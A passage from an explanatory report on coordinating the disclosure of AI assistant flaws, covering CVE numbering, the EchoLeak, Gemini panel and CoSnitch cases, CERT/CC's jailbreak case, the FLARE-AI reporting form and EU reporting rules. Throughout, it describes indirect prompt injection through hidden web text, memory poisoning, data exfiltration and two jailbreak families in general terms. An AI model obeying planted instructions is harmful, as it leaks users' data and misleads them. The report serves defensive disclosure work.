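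The single score is less satisfactory, because an assistant in a phone browser may have access to different data from one in a note-taking app. Microsoft's advisory format links each score to a list of products, so the company could publish different scores under the same identifier.

For the hotel page, the rules give these results:

| Cause | Identifiers | Products listed |
|---|---|---|
| The browser panel sends invisible text to the model | One | Browser |
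| A shared server program drops the label from outside material | One | Browser and phone app |
| The browser and phone app have separate code with the same mistake | Two | One product each |
| The shared model follows the hidden text | Unclear | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the rules were written for code and components, and a model consists largely of numbers learned from data. If those numbers count as shared code, every product that uses the faulty model, including other companies' products, should be listed under one identifier. If the integrator and the model supplier are both numbering authorities, the integrator would then have to tell the supplier and let it assign the identifier first.

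An authority could also treat the model as a component whose functions other products use. Under the rules, the number of identifiers then depends on whether there is a secure way to use the model. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If there isn't, one identifier covers them all.

David C argues that models can't reliably separate commands from the material they process, which supports recording the flaw under a single identifier. But an integrator could deny the assistant access to email, or require the user's approval before it sends anything. If adding such limits counts as secure use, each integrator that fails to add them has a separate vulnerability. People could reasonably disagree that it does, since these limits reduce the harm from a prompt injection without preventing the injection itself.

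The rules for uncertain cases don't help much, because they lead to opposite results. An authority that can't tell whether two problems can be fixed independently should assign one identifier. If it can't tell whether two products share vulnerable code, or whether a component can be used securely, it should assign several. An engineer who doesn't know whether the model or the product code caused a leak could describe that uncertainty in any of these ways.

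The program expects authorities to use their judgment and consult others in difficult cases. They can later merge or split identifiers, and they can list a product as "unknown" while someone investigates whether it is affected. That status would suit shared assistants well. The invented company could publish a record that lists the browser as affected and the phone app as unknown, and update it after testing the app.

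### The CVE program's work on AI

The CVE Program has been trying to clarify its approach to AI for more than two years. By August 2024 it had published a first blog post on the subject, and a working group was defining which AI problems belonged in the catalog, according to meeting minutes (CVE Program, 2024). The group then asked its members, who specialize in the question, which cases they would give an identifier. Minutes from January 2025 describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025).

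The working group later drafted a playbook for organizations that release products with AI features. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that the playbook covers prompt injection, among other flaws, and that the group believes most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This view supports assigning identifiers to particular products, at least when an application has a clear fault. It is less helpful when several well-built applications fail because of the same model.

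Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA wants to work more closely with AI companies. If more model suppliers became numbering authorities, an integrator would more often have to let the supplier decide first whether to assign a CVE ID.

It is hard to list affected products accurately. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain that component. Deana O'Meara of Nvidia said that even finding the right product or engineering team inside a company becomes difficult as reports increase. Both were discussing vulnerabilities in general, but a model that several companies use under different product names creates a similar difficulty.

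AI flaws are also hard to find in the catalog. GCVE's *CWE-1427* describes a category for software that builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for instructions, and a GitLab record uses it. Microsoft put EchoLeak and CoSnitch in older, more general injection categories, so someone who searched only the AI category would miss both. Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort the records for *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, a study of AI flaws in the catalog from 2021 to 2025.

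### Three flaws and their records

EchoLeak, the Gemini panel flaw and CoSnitch all affected assistants that people can use in more than one place. The table combines the vendors' records with the finders' accounts and press reports.

| | EchoLeak | Gemini panel flaw | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-0628 | CVE-2026-24301 |
| Finder | Aim Labs | Unit 42 | Varonis; Microsoft also credits two other people |
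| Reported | January 2025 | October 23, 2025 | December 2025 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | Early January 2026 | August 18, 2026 |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Chrome | Copilot Web |
| Severity | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | High | 8.8; Critical on Microsoft's scale |
| Kind of fix | Server-side | Browser update | Server-side |

Aim Labs is the research team of the security company Aim Security. Microsoft published the record for EchoLeak on June 11, 2025, after finishing the fix. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers didn't have to do anything. The dates for EchoLeak come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

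The record lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot, although the assistant is built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). One entry was enough to describe a repair on Microsoft's servers, but a company couldn't use it to find out whether the attack worked through Copilot in Word, for example. The record also covers only Microsoft's product, while Ravia (2025) warned in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the technique might work on other companies' assistants.

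The Gemini panel flaw shows most clearly why severity can depend on where a feature runs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious browser extension could insert its own code into Gemini's web app when Chrome loaded the app in its side panel. Extensions can also do this when the app is open in an ordinary tab, which Chrome allows by design because many useful extensions change websites.

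In the panel, however, Chrome gave the app access to the camera, the microphone, local files and screenshots of other sites. An extension that took over the panel gained that access too. The victim only had to install the extension and open Gemini. The web app was the same in both places, but an extension controlling it was expected behavior in the tab and a high-severity vulnerability in the panel. The attack didn't depend on misleading the model, so a better-trained Gemini would not have prevented it.

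Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three vulnerabilities in the personal version of Copilot: a link could start a prompt automatically, Copilot could send private data to an outside server, and a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Varonis considers each a serious risk on its own. If Microsoft could fix them independently, the CVE rules would favor three identifiers, but Microsoft's record lists only one. Microsoft may have judged that the flaws depended on one another, or it may have assigned the identifier to only part of the attack.

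The score is also hard to interpret. Microsoft lists the impact as information disclosure, but its CVSS score also includes a high loss of integrity and availability. Planted memories could explain the loss of integrity, but Varonis doesn't describe an outage that would explain the loss of availability. Without the loss of availability, the score would be 8.1 instead of 8.8.

Microsoft lists only "Copilot Web" for CoSnitch, though people can also use a personal account with Copilot in Edge, Windows and phone apps. The attack's automatic link opened the website, so that part may not have affected the other versions. But instructions planted in Copilot's memory of a user could affect any version that shares that memory.

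At least one other Copilot record seems to omit an affected product. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version, and gives CVE-2026-24299 as the identifier Microsoft assigned. The record lists only Microsoft 365 Copilot. Someone searching the catalog for flaws in the consumer version would not find this record.

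## How are reports coordinated when several companies are affected?

An incomplete list of affected products does more harm when the missing product belongs to another company, because that company may not know it has anything to fix. In multi-party disclosure, someone identifies all the affected companies, shares the details under an embargo and gets the companies to agree on a publication date. A finder can write to each vendor separately, as Simonovich did with HashJack, or ask a coordinator to manage the case.

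### From one report to many companies

If the flaw behind the invented hotel page is in the shared model, the supplier is best placed to list the other affected companies, since it knows its customers. But it may not know which of them let the model read web pages or send email. Each integrator knows that about its own product, so a full list requires information from both the supplier and the integrators.

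Competing suppliers are harder to identify because no contract or shared code connects them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one AI system often works on others. They estimate that a finder could spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organizations.

The next question is who should learn of the flaw first during the embargo. If a supplier has thousands of customers, telling them all would in effect publish the flaw. It could first tell the integrators whose products give the model the most access, and tell the rest once a repair is ready. Open-source projects face a similar choice. In October 2026, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI tools discover. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan lets a project's maintainers decide who learns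 first. For a shared model, the supplier would make that decision. But a supplier that also sells its own assistant has a reason to protect that product before its customers' products.

Agreeing on a disclosure date is also difficult, because a company that has already fixed its server gains little by waiting for one that still has to update a phone app.

### How a coordinator follows a case

CERT/CC manages cases through VINCE, an online platform where it can contact the finder and vendors. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles reports from FLARE-AI, a new AI reporting system. Staff from CERT/CC and a specialist AI response team review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also assign CVE identifiers and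 publish a vulnerability note, CERT/CC's form of advisory. CERT/CC can't force a company to fix anything, so it applies pressure mainly through its ability to publish.

The Vultron protocol, which CERT/CC's Allen Householder published in 2022, is a formal model of cases with several parties, as Longpre and colleagues explain. It describes the state of a case through six yes-or-no facts:

- the vendor knows about the flaw
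- a fix is ready
- users have the fix
- the public knows about the flaw
- a working attack is public
- someone has observed real attacks

The first three have to happen in order, since a vendor can't prepare a fix for a flaw it hasn't heard of. That leaves four stages for the vendor. The other three can occur in any combination, which gives eight possibilities, so a case with one vendor has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states.

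Each vendor has its own stage, but the three public facts are the same for all of them. Three companies could therefore be in 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 512 combinations of states. In the hotel example, the search page's owner might have finished its repair while another integrator had not yet heard of the flaw. If a working attack then became public, that integrator would be in a much worse position without having done anything.

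Vultron also tracks each participant's progress on the report, such as whether they have judged it valid, and whether an embargo is proposed, active or over. This helps a coordinator notice when one vendor has closed a report while others are still working on it.

The coordination model fits AI flaws less well when nobody can tell whether a fix is complete. In the invented tests of the hotel page, restoring a label reduced the attack's success rate in the browser from 40% to about 7%. Vendors might disagree about whether that counts as a fix, so they would need to agree on how to measure one before setting a disclosure date.

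### Two jailbreaks and eight services

In one AI case, CERT/CC coordinated reports of two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' assistants with almost the same wording. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle with reporting one each. Kuzsmar's relied on fictional scenarios and affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's relied on asking the assistant how it should not answer, and affected all of these except Meta AI.

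CERT/CC put both jailbreaks in one case and published its note on April 25, 2025. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low severity on its own, but considered the risk greater because so many services shared the weakness.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Called the problem a traditional jailbreak |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
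| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Not listed | Unknown | Not listed |

DeepSeek replied after three weeks. It said that the model had hallucinated the "system prompt" it seemed to reveal, so nothing had leaked, and that the problem was a jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. It also promised to keep improving the model's protection. The vendor section of CERT/CC's note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although both jailbreaks work on DeepSeek according to the note's description. CERT/CC may have adopted the status DeepSeek gave itself without changing the description.

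The note also doesn't make clear which services had been fixed when the details became public. It says that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. Some other companies may have replied privately.

Microsoft's absence from the vendor list matters because Copilot uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI might have been able to protect Copilot by changing a model, or Microsoft might have needed to change its own filters. The note doesn't specify which company was responsible or whether anyone contacted Microsoft.

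CERT/CC reached seven companies through one case and listed all the affected services in one public record. According to Piao and colleagues, an earlier team directly told several providers of commercial language models that invisible characters could disrupt their systems, but it received little response, and most providers made no fix at the time.

### Proposals for a process designed for AI

Several researchers have argued that AI needs its own version of this process. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed one because people who found harmful behavior in AI systems had no structured way to report it. Their process would cover safety problems as well as security flaws. The DEF CON trial with the OLMo model tested parts of the idea the same year. Participants received a description of the model's purpose and limits, so they could argue that it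 had failed to work as intended.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which summarizes a proposal by Longpre and others, calls for a standard report form, legal language to protect researchers who act in good faith, and bounties for a wider range of flaws. It also recommends a central organization to triage reports and coordinate the affected parties. Such an organization could have asked Microsoft and OpenAI which of them needed to act on the Copilot jailbreaks. A standard form needs only people willing to use it, but a central organization would need staff, money and the trust of competing companies.

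### What FLARE-AI's developers found

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, began with the form. Its developers compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organizations and incident databases. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, CERT/CC and the bounty platform HackerOne. Fourteen of the experts were academics, the largest group, and nine worked for AI developers. Most of the organizations were North American or European.

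Of the 12 systems, three let finders stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organizations. OpenAI's form, on the Bugcrowd platform, was the shortest, with seven fields. The longest, with 53, belonged to ATLAS, a project on attacks against AI run by the nonprofit MITRE. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients said they needed this information to set priorities, and a vendor also needs it to warn the other companies when publication is imminent.

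Cooperation may be less common than the number of systems with a coordination process suggests. The researchers counted systems that had a process for sharing reports with others, such as governments or affected vendors, even if that process didn't include competitors. They found little sign that AI developers share reports with competitors, but their evidence comes mostly from published forms and interviews, so they could have missed private exchanges between companies.

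### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI accepts reports about any AI system. People filing a report first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system refuses the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because sending the material may be illegal even as evidence.

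The first two answers on the form determine which later questions appear. For the hotel page, the finder would answer that nobody had lost money yet but an attacker could use the flaw, so the form would classify it as a vulnerability. Once a traveler had paid the fake site, the form would also include questions about the harm.

Only six fields are required, but finders can fill in up to 30. The optional details include a conversation ID, steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files and the finder's plans for publication. Finders can select "unknown" for the model. The developers added this option after security researchers tried early versions of the form with flaws they had already found.

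FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organizations' software can read. Vendors sort flaws in different ways, so the system can also convert a report to other formats, such as the one CERT/CC uses. If the finder only downloads the file, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Otherwise, the system suggests recipients based on the report, such as the developer of the named model, a coordinator and an incident database, and the finder chooses among them.

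This works best when the finder knows which model is involved. If someone reports a flaw in the browser panel and selects "unknown" for the model, the system can't directly identify the model supplier, so a coordinator would have to ask the browser's maker. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or connections to another company's model as future work. Finders of flaws in shared features most need help in these cases.

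A finder who sends a report to every recipient the form suggests could lose a bounty under The Browser Company's or Microsoft's rules. A warning beside each affected vendor's name would make the form safer.

### Adoption since July 2026

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration version when it opened to the public on July 1, 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it could deliver reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. CERT/CC is the clearest example, since FLARE-AI can send reports into VINCE. Finders may still have to download the file and send it to other recipients themselves.

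Longpre and colleagues had not measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports, quicker triage or better coordination. Its developers don't appear to have published usage figures since the launch. The early trials with security researchers helped them find confusing terms and missing options, but making the form easier to complete won't necessarily speed up repairs.

Official backing could make companies more likely to connect to the system. In June 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database of them. Some of the people behind FLARE-AI advised on the bill, according to *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026).

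### What AI developers share with one another

The largest American AI developers already have a private exchange for vulnerability information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025, all of its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and tampering with training data as examples of vulnerabilities it covers.

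Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the agreement's use as unclear. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Outsiders can't judge how much the exchange has achieved, because the Forum didn't give the number of flaws or name any repair that followed.

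This may be consistent with the finding that developers rarely forward reports, since a company can give its rivals a collection of jailbreaks without passing on each report from an outside finder. The Forum also focuses on large risks to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak would fit that focus, but hidden text that sends travelers to a fake booking site might not, even if it worked on every member's assistant.

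Another limit is that the Forum doesn't include every affected company. DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, three of the eight services in CERT/CC's case, belong to companies outside it, and most integrators aren't members either. The Forum has said it plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a wider exchange called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The alliance has more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A group of that size could include many integrators, but it would also have to trust far more people with unpublished flaws.

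The US government has its own coordination program, Gold Eagle, which is meant to be a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much but that the program could help organizations decide what to repair first.

### Competition between recipients

AI developers have commercial reasons not to tell rivals about a flaw. A report may reveal how a product works, and a competitor that fixes its own assistant first could advertise that it did so. Companies must also make sure their cooperation doesn't break antitrust law.

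The Forum's agreement shows that rivals will share at least some information if they have legal protection. The Forum says its arrangements safeguard intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules. But companies may also worry that sharing could create new legal duties. In its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum advised against exchanges that accidentally trigger an obligation to report to the authorities.

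Longpre expects attitudes to change, recalling in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that software companies once "didn't want to hear about security bugs either". The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a company has less reason to forward a report that helps a rival than to accept one about its own product. FLARE-AI partly avoids this problem by letting the finder write to all the companies directly, so none of them has to decide whether to warn the others.

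### Leaks from a central channel

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a system that collects unpublished flaws is an attractive target for attackers. They say that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally and that the finder controls who receives them. They also describe access controls that would give developers the full technical details but give incident databases only the public information.

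These measures protect the channel, but they can't stop a recipient from leaking a report. Suppose, for illustration, that each company independently has a 2% chance of leaking a flaw during the embargo. With three companies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With 12, it is about 22%. Because the risk grows with each recipient, a finder shouldn't send full details to everyone who might be affected.

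A coordinator can reduce the risk of a leak by first asking each company whether it has the relevant kind of feature, such as an assistant that reads web pages, and then sending the hotel page only to those that do. The coordinator also has to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk that attackers find the same flaw before most of the affected companies know about it.

### Too many reports for too many companies

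If many models share a weakness, sharing reports more widely could overwhelm the teams that read them. Ten finders who each sent the same jailbreak to 12 companies would create 120 reports about one problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that systems like FLARE-AI may have to handle a large number of reports, many of them not serious. She also said the systems need credible organizations behind them.

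Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI suggested that it should recognize reports with similar meanings, because an exact comparison would miss a jailbreak with a few words changed. A coordinator can do more by reproducing the flaw once and sending each company a single checked report. But that takes time, and CERT/CC would face the same flood of reports if every finder went there first. Smaller companies may find it harder to process reports automatically, so a system designed for large developers could leave them with more work.

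Companies could also reserve private, multi-party disclosure for the most serious flaws. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but treats most problems with a model's behavior as a separate category. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If companies adopted this scale, they could agree that jailbreaks above a certain grade should go to every affected developer.

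Indirect prompt injection is harder to sort this way. Under Transluce's definition, a security vulnerability must have a specific, feasible technical fix. The flaw that makes the server program drop a label from the hotel page would qualify, but a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions might not, even though it could affect many more companies.

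## When is a flaw fixed, and when should it be made public?

Companies that want to publish a flaw on the same day first have to agree on what counts as fixed. When a website and a phone app share an assistant, a repair might reach the website within an hour and the app two weeks later. An attacker who rewords the hidden text used in the attack may still get past the repair on both.

### Four kinds of repair

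Vendors can change the model, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict what the assistant can do, or ship a new version of the browser or app. The times below are rough.

| Repair | Time to reach users | Surfaces it covers | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Weeks or months; about a day to restore an older version | Every product that moves to the repaired version | Reworded instructions |
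| Adding a server filter | Hours or days | Those whose traffic passes through the filter | The same instruction in another language or in an image |
| Restricting a tool | Minutes to days, if the control is on the server | Those that use the restricted tool | False answers, and leaks through other tools |
| Shipping a new browser or app | Days or weeks, and longer for users who don't update | That browser or app only | The same attack on other surfaces and on old copies |

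Changing the model has the widest reach, since it can also protect other companies' products. But an integrator may stay on the older version for a while because a new one can disrupt its prompts. Retraining also only reduces how often the model follows planted instructions, so some will still work. Later tuning can bring a flaw back, so the invented company should test every new model version with the hotel page.

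A server filter checks what the assistant reads for planted instructions, or what it writes for suspicious links. But attackers can keep trying different wordings. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 22 has about a 90% chance of finding one that works.

Restricting a tool can limit an attack that the vendor doesn't recognize. If the browser panel can't send email until the user approves the message, an attacker can't remove that step by rewording the hidden text. But the assistant could still recommend the fake booking site or leak data by loading an image from an address that contains the stolen text. Restrictions can also be too narrow, as Perplexity's block on opening local files was.

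A new version of the browser or app fixes the flaw in the fewest products. An Edge update, for example, would not protect someone who uses Copilot in WhatsApp.

For a serious flaw, it makes sense for the vendor to restrict the tool on the first day and then repair the code that caused it. The vendor can lift the restriction once tests show the repair works, and leave retraining for later.

Those tests need a clear target. Even with correct labels, the invented browser panel still followed the hidden text in about 7% of attempts, which is too often to count as fixed if the result is a leaked email. A better definition of "fixed" would name the surface, the harm and an acceptable rate. For example, the company might test the original page and a set of reworded pages 299 times each, and require that none of the attempts make the browser panel send email. The company could then be 95% confident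 that each page's success rate is below 1%.

Outsiders can help find variants that the vendor missed, but they may earn nothing for it. Microsoft could refuse to pay someone who gets past a week-old fix to Copilot, because it excludes publicly known flaws and patterns it is already working on.

### When one product is fixed and another isn't

Publishing a flaw as soon as one product is fixed can expose people who use the others. Microsoft reported its HashJack fix for Edge on October 27, 2025, 22 days before Perplexity applied its final fix to Comet. If Simonovich had published when Microsoft reported its fix, he could have exposed Comet's users to data theft.

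Attackers can move much faster than that. The makers of WordPress, a system for running websites, released fixes for a critical flaw on July 17, 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first probing for the flaw at 23:29 UTC the same day. WordPress is open-source, so attackers could compare the old and new code, which they can't do when a vendor fixes an assistant on its own servers. But an attack like HashJack takes so little technical work that a public description may be enough for others to repeat it.

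Simonovich avoided this problem by waiting for the last repair before publishing. But waiting lets the slowest company decide how long the other companies' users remain uninformed, so the finder still needs a deadline.

### What a broken embargo costs

An embargo can also break before a fix is released, as happened in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Daubois (2026) gives the timeline in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The team had opened an advisory on August 27, and those who knew about the flaws expected to publish on October 22. On October 20, screenshots of a leaked attack tool spread on social media, and the PHP project moved the release up by a day.

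The leak also led to bad advice. The most common suggestion was to turn off a setting, which helped against only one of the flaws, and Daubois didn't see the main official stopgap for the other in any of the write-ups he read. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had it. A leak about a shared assistant could cause similar confusion. For instance, people might turn off the browser panel but keep using a vulnerable phone app.

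Secrecy hadn't fully protected PHP's users either. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attack attempts to October 17, three days before the leak, and mass activity to shortly after the patches. The leak didn't start the attacks, though it made the response harder. A small team of maintainers had known about the issue two years earlier, according to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

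### How long vendors ask finders to wait

Many finders give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they make it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish that limit. It publishes after 90 days if the vendor has no fix. If the vendor releases one in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. CERT/CC's usual limit is 45 days, close to the 50 days it gave most of the companies it notified about the two jailbreaks.

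Ninety days is ample time for a server filter but may be too short for a new model. When several companies are involved, the disclosure date also depends on which report the 90 days are counted from. In the HashJack case, 90 days from the first message to Perplexity would have ended on October 28, three weeks before Comet's final fix. Counting from the report to Microsoft would have moved the date to November 18, the day of that fix.

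Google's reward programs ask outside finders for "reasonable notice" instead of a set number of days. Brown and Jaycox sum up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence." Google doesn't try to control which flaws finders publish or how, and its staff comment on drafts that finders choose to share.

Under its coordinated disclosure terms, Microsoft asks finders to withhold details until it has had a chance to offer a tested fix, with no fixed deadline. If attacks have already begun, Microsoft wants to work with the finder on an earlier warning.

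OpenAI encourages responsible disclosure and refers people who find flaws to its bounty rules. Those rules have asked them to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team approves publication, which the team aims to do within 90 days of the report. Anthropic's terms vary by program. One program lets people publish cyberattack jailbreaks on an agreed date, while another requires Anthropic's consent to publish biological ones.

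These differences matter most when a vendor is slow. A finder who publishes after giving Google reasonable notice risks losing little more than the reward. If a vendor requires approval, a finder who publishes without it could also lose the protection of the vendor's promise not to sue, which normally covers only people who follow the rules.

### When a vendor declines to fix a flaw

Google did not consider the HashJack flaw a vulnerability, and a vendor that takes that position has little reason to ask anyone to keep the flaw secret. Publication also lets people protect themselves, for instance by turning the feature off, and lets other researchers judge whether the refusal to fix the flaw was reasonable.

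When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the main argument against publishing it is that users may remain exposed indefinitely. Leaving out the exact wording of a prompt injection doesn't help much, because others can often write their own version from a general description. Other vendors may have the same flaw and still be working on a fix. The refusal may also be a mistake, as when Bugcrowd dismissed the HashJack report about Comet before the case received a critical rating.

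These are good reasons to delay publication, but not to keep quiet permanently. The finder can appeal with a clearer demonstration of harm and give the other vendors time to finish. If the appeal fails, the finder should publish enough for users to know which surfaces are affected and what they can turn off.

### Server-side fixes without notice

A vendor can repair an assistant on its own servers without telling anyone. There are reasonable arguments for keeping the repair quiet. Users have nothing to install, and an announcement could help attackers look for variants while the repair is incomplete. A vendor may also adjust its filters so often that few people would read a notice about each change.

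But a repair doesn't undo earlier harm. If the hotel page made an assistant send someone's email to a stranger last month, that person may need to change passwords or warn contacts. Some attacks also have effects that can outlast the repair. CoSnitch could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, and blocking new ones wouldn't by itself remove those already there. If the flaw stays secret, other companies can't check their own assistants for it.

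Vendors should give notice when a flaw could have exposed private data or changed someone's account before it was fixed. The notice can wait until other affected companies have fixed the flaw too. A vendor that improves a filter after an internal test, with no sign that anyone was at risk, has much less reason to give notice. Microsoft already publishes CVE records for some Copilot flaws that it has fixed on its servers, so announcing such repairs is practical.

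### What vendors must report in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since September 11, 2026, it has required vendors to tell European authorities about some flaws. Most of its other rules apply from December 11, 2027.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a report is triggered by either an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Severe incidents include those that compromise important data or could let malicious code run.

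The deadlines therefore start when the company becomes aware that a criminal has used the hotel page against a real user. If a finder reports the flaw but has tested the page only on their own account, the company has a flaw to fix but no exploitation to report. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that "becoming aware" should have the same meaning as in the EU's guidelines on personal data breaches. Those guidelines require a reasonable degree of certainty, so a company may briefly investigate a suspicion before the deadlines start.

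| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The company, the product and the type of event |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General nature of the problem, and what the company and users can do |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Full description, severity, impact and details of the repair |
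| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the notification | Full description, severity, likely cause and measures taken |

The 14-day deadline for the final report may not suit AI flaws. ENISA's form has a field for when a "corrective or mitigating measure" became available, and restricting a tool on the first evening could count as one. The final report might then be due months before the supplier retrains the model. The form also has no separate field for the AI model, so authorities could have trouble connecting reports about different products that use the same model.

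Companies file each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the report goes to ENISA and to the national computer security incident response team in the country where the company has its main establishment. That team shares the report with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, the team may delay sharing it if doing so would create a security risk, and ENISA may at first receive only part of the information.

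These reports aren't public, although ENISA adds fixed vulnerabilities to a European database. The law also requires companies to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, what they can do about it. A vendor covered by the law therefore can't keep a server-side fix entirely secret once it knows attackers have used the flaw.

The law treats flaws in outside components differently. A company has to report such a flaw only if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If attackers used a flaw in a shared component against one browser, other companies that use the component wouldn't have to report it unless it was also exploited in their products.

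From December 2027, companies will also have to tell a component's maker about a vulnerability, unless they can confirm that the maker already knows. This could reduce the risk that an integrator fixes its own product and never warns the model supplier. But it isn't clear whether a model running on the supplier's servers counts as a component.

No amendment delayed the start of the reporting duties. The European Commission issued non-binding guidance on July 27, 2026. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* presents the guidance as part of a wider effort that includes the Digital Omnibus, a proposal from November 2025. Among other changes, the proposal would let companies report incidents under several EU laws in one place.

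Little public evidence exists yet about how the system works in practice. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed that the platform was live by September 14, but ENISA's first trend report may not appear until September 2028. ENISA also planned to let anyone report vulnerabilities voluntarily sometime after the launch, which would give finders another place to go when a vendor refuses to act.

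### Which surfaces count as products

The reporting duties apply to "products with digital elements," which include software that people install and the remote processing it depends on. For the invented company, the result would probably be:

| Surface | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Yes | Users install it and run it on their own devices |
| Phone app | Yes | Users install it and run it on their own devices |
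| Server behind the browser and app | Yes, as part of those products | The company developed it, and the assistant can't work without it |
| Search website | Usually not | Users only visit it through a browser |

A free browser or app can still be covered if the company uses it to make money from other services or requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising.

The law gives the example of a phone app that needs an interface or database on the manufacturer's server. The server program that prepares web pages for the invented assistant fits this example well. On the company's servers, the law covers only the processing that the product needs for its functions.

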